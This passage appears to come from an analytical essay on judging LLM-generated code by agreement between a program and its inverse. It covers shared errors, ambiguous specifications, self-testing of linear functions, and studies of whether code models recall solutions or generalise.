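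A small share of inverses that search with a forward solution can make agreement much less reliable. Suppose a model solves the original task with probability 0.2 and makes one particular error with probability 0.5, while its other errors are too scattered to match anything. When it works out an inverse afresh, suppose it is right with probability 0.2 and makes the corresponding error with probability 0.01. A matching program is then correct with probability 0.89. That probability falls to 0.14 if every inverse instead searches with a forward solution, and to 0.43 if only one in five does.

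The search construction also appears in the Lean proofs. To show that every program has a partner, Dai and colleagues define the partner of p as the inverse that takes an output o and lists all inputs i with p(i) = o. A one-to-one pairing has to give wrong programs partners too, so this is not a flaw in the proof. But it means every wrong program has a matching wrong inverse, which a model can write without working out how to invert anything.

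Searching is harmless if the forward solution inside the inverse uses a different algorithm. One of the generated inverses for 1999D tries every candidate for t and every way to fill the question marks. It never counts how many letters of t it has matched, so it cannot make the dominant error, a mistake in that count. It is extremely slow, needing up to about 8 billion comparisons for "ab??e", but the dominant error already appears on s = "a?" and t = "ab", where the faulty program writes "aa" and reports that no replacement works. An exhaustive search can therefore be a useful check if the error shows up on small inputs.

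### When both programs answer the wrong question

The theory behind triangulation assumes that every task description is unambiguous. If a description is ambiguous, two programs can match perfectly because both solve a task the user did not intend.

Suppose a user asks for three distinct elements that sum to zero, meaning distinct values, but the model interprets "distinct" as different positions. Its program will wrongly return three zeros for [0, 0, 0]. If the transformed description keeps the word "distinct", the model may make the same mistake there. Both programs then correctly solve the misread task and its transformation, so a correctness-coupling relation accepts them. More test inputs or a completely different algorithm would not reveal the mistake.

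If the model interprets the task independently each time, matches favour the reading it chooses more often. Suppose it chooses the unintended reading with probability 0.7 and solves the task perfectly under either reading. Two programs share the unintended reading with probability 0.49 and the intended one with probability 0.09, so about 84% of matches are wrong. The transformation can also accidentally remove the ambiguity. If the new description says "at different positions", solutions to it will all follow that reading, and the check will reject the programs the user wanted.

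When both readings are common, the sample may contain two groups of programs, each with its own matching witnesses. Showing the user an input on which the groups differ, such as [0, 0, 0], would reveal the ambiguity. If the model always chooses the same reading, the ambiguity can't be detected from the sample.

### A relation that many wrong functions satisfy

Some relations hold for families of wrong programs even when no two witnesses share a mistake. Suppose a program should return 3x, and a tester checks that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The function 3x passes, but so does 5x, because 5(x + y) = 5x + 5y.

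Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, studied how to get a guarantee from such identities. For whole numbers, the tester needs only one known value in addition to the identity. The identity gives f(2) = f(1) + f(1) and f(3) = f(2) + f(1), and continuing this way gives f(n) = n × f(1). If f(1) = 3, the function must be 3n. When the function takes more inputs, the tester needs more values. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, considers functions that take k bits and return one, with addition modulo 2. If such a function is linear, its values on the k inputs that contain a single 1 determine all the others.

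This reasoning requires the identity to hold for all inputs, but a tester can try only some of them. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues therefore relate the probability that a random pair u, v violates the identity to the program's distance from the nearest linear function. This distance is the share of inputs on which the program and that function differ. A low violation rate can show that the program is close to some linear function, but not which one.

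Checking f(1) directly can miss a wrong program. Suppose the program works with numbers modulo 100 and returns 5x for every input except 1, where it returns 3. It passes the direct check and violates the identity on only about 3% of random pairs. A better check picks a random r and computes f(r + 1) − f(r), which should be 3. This program gives 5 for 98 of the 100 values of r, so the check almost always exposes it.

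The same trick can correct a program that is wrong on only a few inputs. To find the value at x, the user computes f(x + r) − f(r) for several random r and takes the most common result. If the program differs from 3x on a fraction δ of inputs, each attempt gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. According to *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), a user can make both the tester and the corrector accurate with probability 1 − β, for a small error probability β of their choice.

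The guarantee depends on the value f(1) = 3, which does not follow from the identity. That value is obvious from the request, but no similarly short list of values determines the right program for 1999D. A few trusted values still help any consistency check. For 1999D, the contest's own samples would rule out every matching pair based on the dominant error.

### Correctness, general method and understanding

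When two programs match, a user might conclude that the selected program is correct, or, more strongly, that the model solved the task with a method that also works on unfamiliar tasks, or even that the model understands the task. These conclusions need different evidence.

For example, Base64 is a standard way of writing binary data as text. Public code contains many copies of its encoder and decoder, often side by side, so a model could reproduce both from memory. They would match, and the encoder would be correct, but this would not show that the model could write an encoder for a new format. Conversely, a model might devise a sound general method for a new format but make a slip in the code, so that its program would be wrong.

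Dai and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their paper's first version, in November 2025, that consistency raises confidence that programs reflect "accurate generalization rather than spurious statistical correlations". The newest abstract refers instead to confidence in correctness, which fits the evidence better. Their theorem concerns the probability that a program is correct, and their experiments measure how often selected programs are correct. Neither addresses how the model arrived at its answer.

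The argument offers even less support for a claim about understanding. It relies on the stochastic-parrot assumption that the model does not understand the task, so a match cannot show that it does. There is also no agreed test of understanding, whereas researchers can test for a general method by changing tasks and seeing whether the model adapts.

### Testing for recall by altering tasks

In such a test, researchers change a familiar task so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared ordinary tasks with counterfactual versions, such as programming in a variant of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. The models of the time did much worse on the altered versions, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the changed rule, so failing to notice the change does not explain its lower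 scores.

*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to two sets of Python tasks, MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each reference solution, then wrote a new description as close as possible to the old one. As a control, GPT-5 also reworded the original descriptions without changing the tasks.

They measured the relative drop in accuracy, which is 1 minus the accuracy on the new version divided by the accuracy on the original. A drop of 0.5 means that the model lost half its accuracy. The average drops across models were:

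| Benchmark | Reworded task | Task with changed logic |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.054 | 0.459 |

Greater difficulty does not seem to explain the result. Four programmers rated 79% of the altered BigCodeBench tasks as similar in difficulty to the originals, 11% as harder and 10% as easier.

Pure recall also does not explain the results. A model that could only repeat the original solutions would fail almost every altered task, yet the tested models kept more than half of their accuracy on BigCodeBench and nearly 90% on MBPP+.

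To identify failures caused by repeating the old solution, Zhang and colleagues multiply the accuracy drop by the average similarity between the model's new answers and the original solutions. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on BigCodeBench, the drop is 0.444 and the similarity is 0.213, which gives an index of 0.095. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, so 0.213 is rather low, and many failures may be unsuccessful attempts at the new task. Zhang and colleagues also note that the index does not show whether a task was in the training data.

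Training affected the index more than it affected accuracy. Further training on worked solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on held-out original tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, and raised the index from 0.072 to 0.182. The test tasks were not in this extra training, so the model had not memorised their solutions from it. It seems to have become worse at adapting familiar patterns to changed requirements. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs for working correctly, brought accuracy to 26.8% and the index to only 0.080.

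Other experiments differ in how much recall they suggest. *AlgoBench* (2026) changes a problem's constraints so that the original algorithm no longer works. For example, allowing negative distances in a route-finding problem would break a standard algorithm. Across five models, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell by 16.0% on average.

*AlgoBench* also measured how often models fell back on the outdated algorithm. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 3.6% to 30.0% when the prompt included the original problem. In triangulation, showing the original task or its solution next to the inverse task might similarly lead the model to reuse the forward algorithm. Requesting the two programs separately seems safer, although nobody has tested this for inverse tasks.

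*RepoReasoner* (2026) tests whether models can predict the output of code after a rewrite that preserves its logic. Qwen-2.5-14B's success rate fell from 50.8% to 42.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained for step-by-step reasoning, fell from 46.8% to 43.8%. The paper attributes the drops to memorisation, but the rewritten code may also be harder to read.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026), by contrast, reports that most models had low sensitivity to changes in a task on most code-generation benchmarks, which suggests that they were generalising. MBPP was an exception, with higher sensitivity across models. High sensitivity can also come from gaps in a model's knowledge, so it does not prove memorisation.

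Together, these experiments suggest that the models relied partly on familiar solutions and could often adapt them. Most of the models were small or are now well behind the strongest ones, so the size of the effects may be different in stronger models.

### What would show generalisation

A convincing test would use tasks whose solutions the model could not have seen. Recent problems help, which is why Dai and colleagues used contest problems from February to April 2025. But a new problem can still have a well-known solution. Altered tasks address this better if the familiar solution fails on them. *UniCode* (2025) changes the reasoning a problem requires, so that remembering a solution should not be enough.

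The test would also need a reworded control, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, and altered tasks of similar difficulty. The model would have to succeed across many such changes, because one success could be luck or recall of a different solution. Researchers would also need reference solutions or trusted tests to judge the answers. If they judged by agreement between programs, shared mistakes would count as successes. A consistency check without an oracle therefore cannot establish generalisation on its own.

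A model could solve an unusual inverse task by recalling a forward solution and putting it inside a generic search loop. It could do this even when the inverse solution itself is unlikely to be in the training data, as with a program that lists every string t for which a 1999D input has no answer. To count a match as evidence of generalisation, researchers would have to rule this out, for example by inspecting the inverse solution or requiring it to run on inputs too large to search.

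### Is a higher probability enough?

Defenders of triangulation can reply that a user choosing among programs does not need the model to generalise, because a correct encoder works equally well whether the model remembered it or worked it out. On this view, a matching witness is useful for selection to the extent that it raises the probability that the program is correct.

This is a good answer to the objection about recall. But the user also needs to know how high the probability is. Suppose a correct program is worth G to the user, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining is worth nothing. Returning a program that is correct with probability P is worthwhile only if

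P × G > (1 − P) × L, or equivalently P > L / (G + L).

If a wrong program does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, P must exceed 0.9 to justify returning the program. In the earlier example, where one inverse in five was searched with a forward solution, a match raised the chance of correctness from 0.2 to 0.43. That is a large improvement, but 0.43 would still be too low even if L equalled G.

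Recall also affects whether a probability measured on one set of tasks applies to another. Suppose that on well-known tasks, 90 of every 100 matching programs are correct, and that the model remembered 70 of those 90. On unfamiliar tasks it would lose those 70 correct matches. If the 10 wrong matches remained, only 20 of 30 matching programs would be correct, and the probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.67. Users should therefore check a measured probability on tasks like their own, including some with trusted answers, before relying on it.
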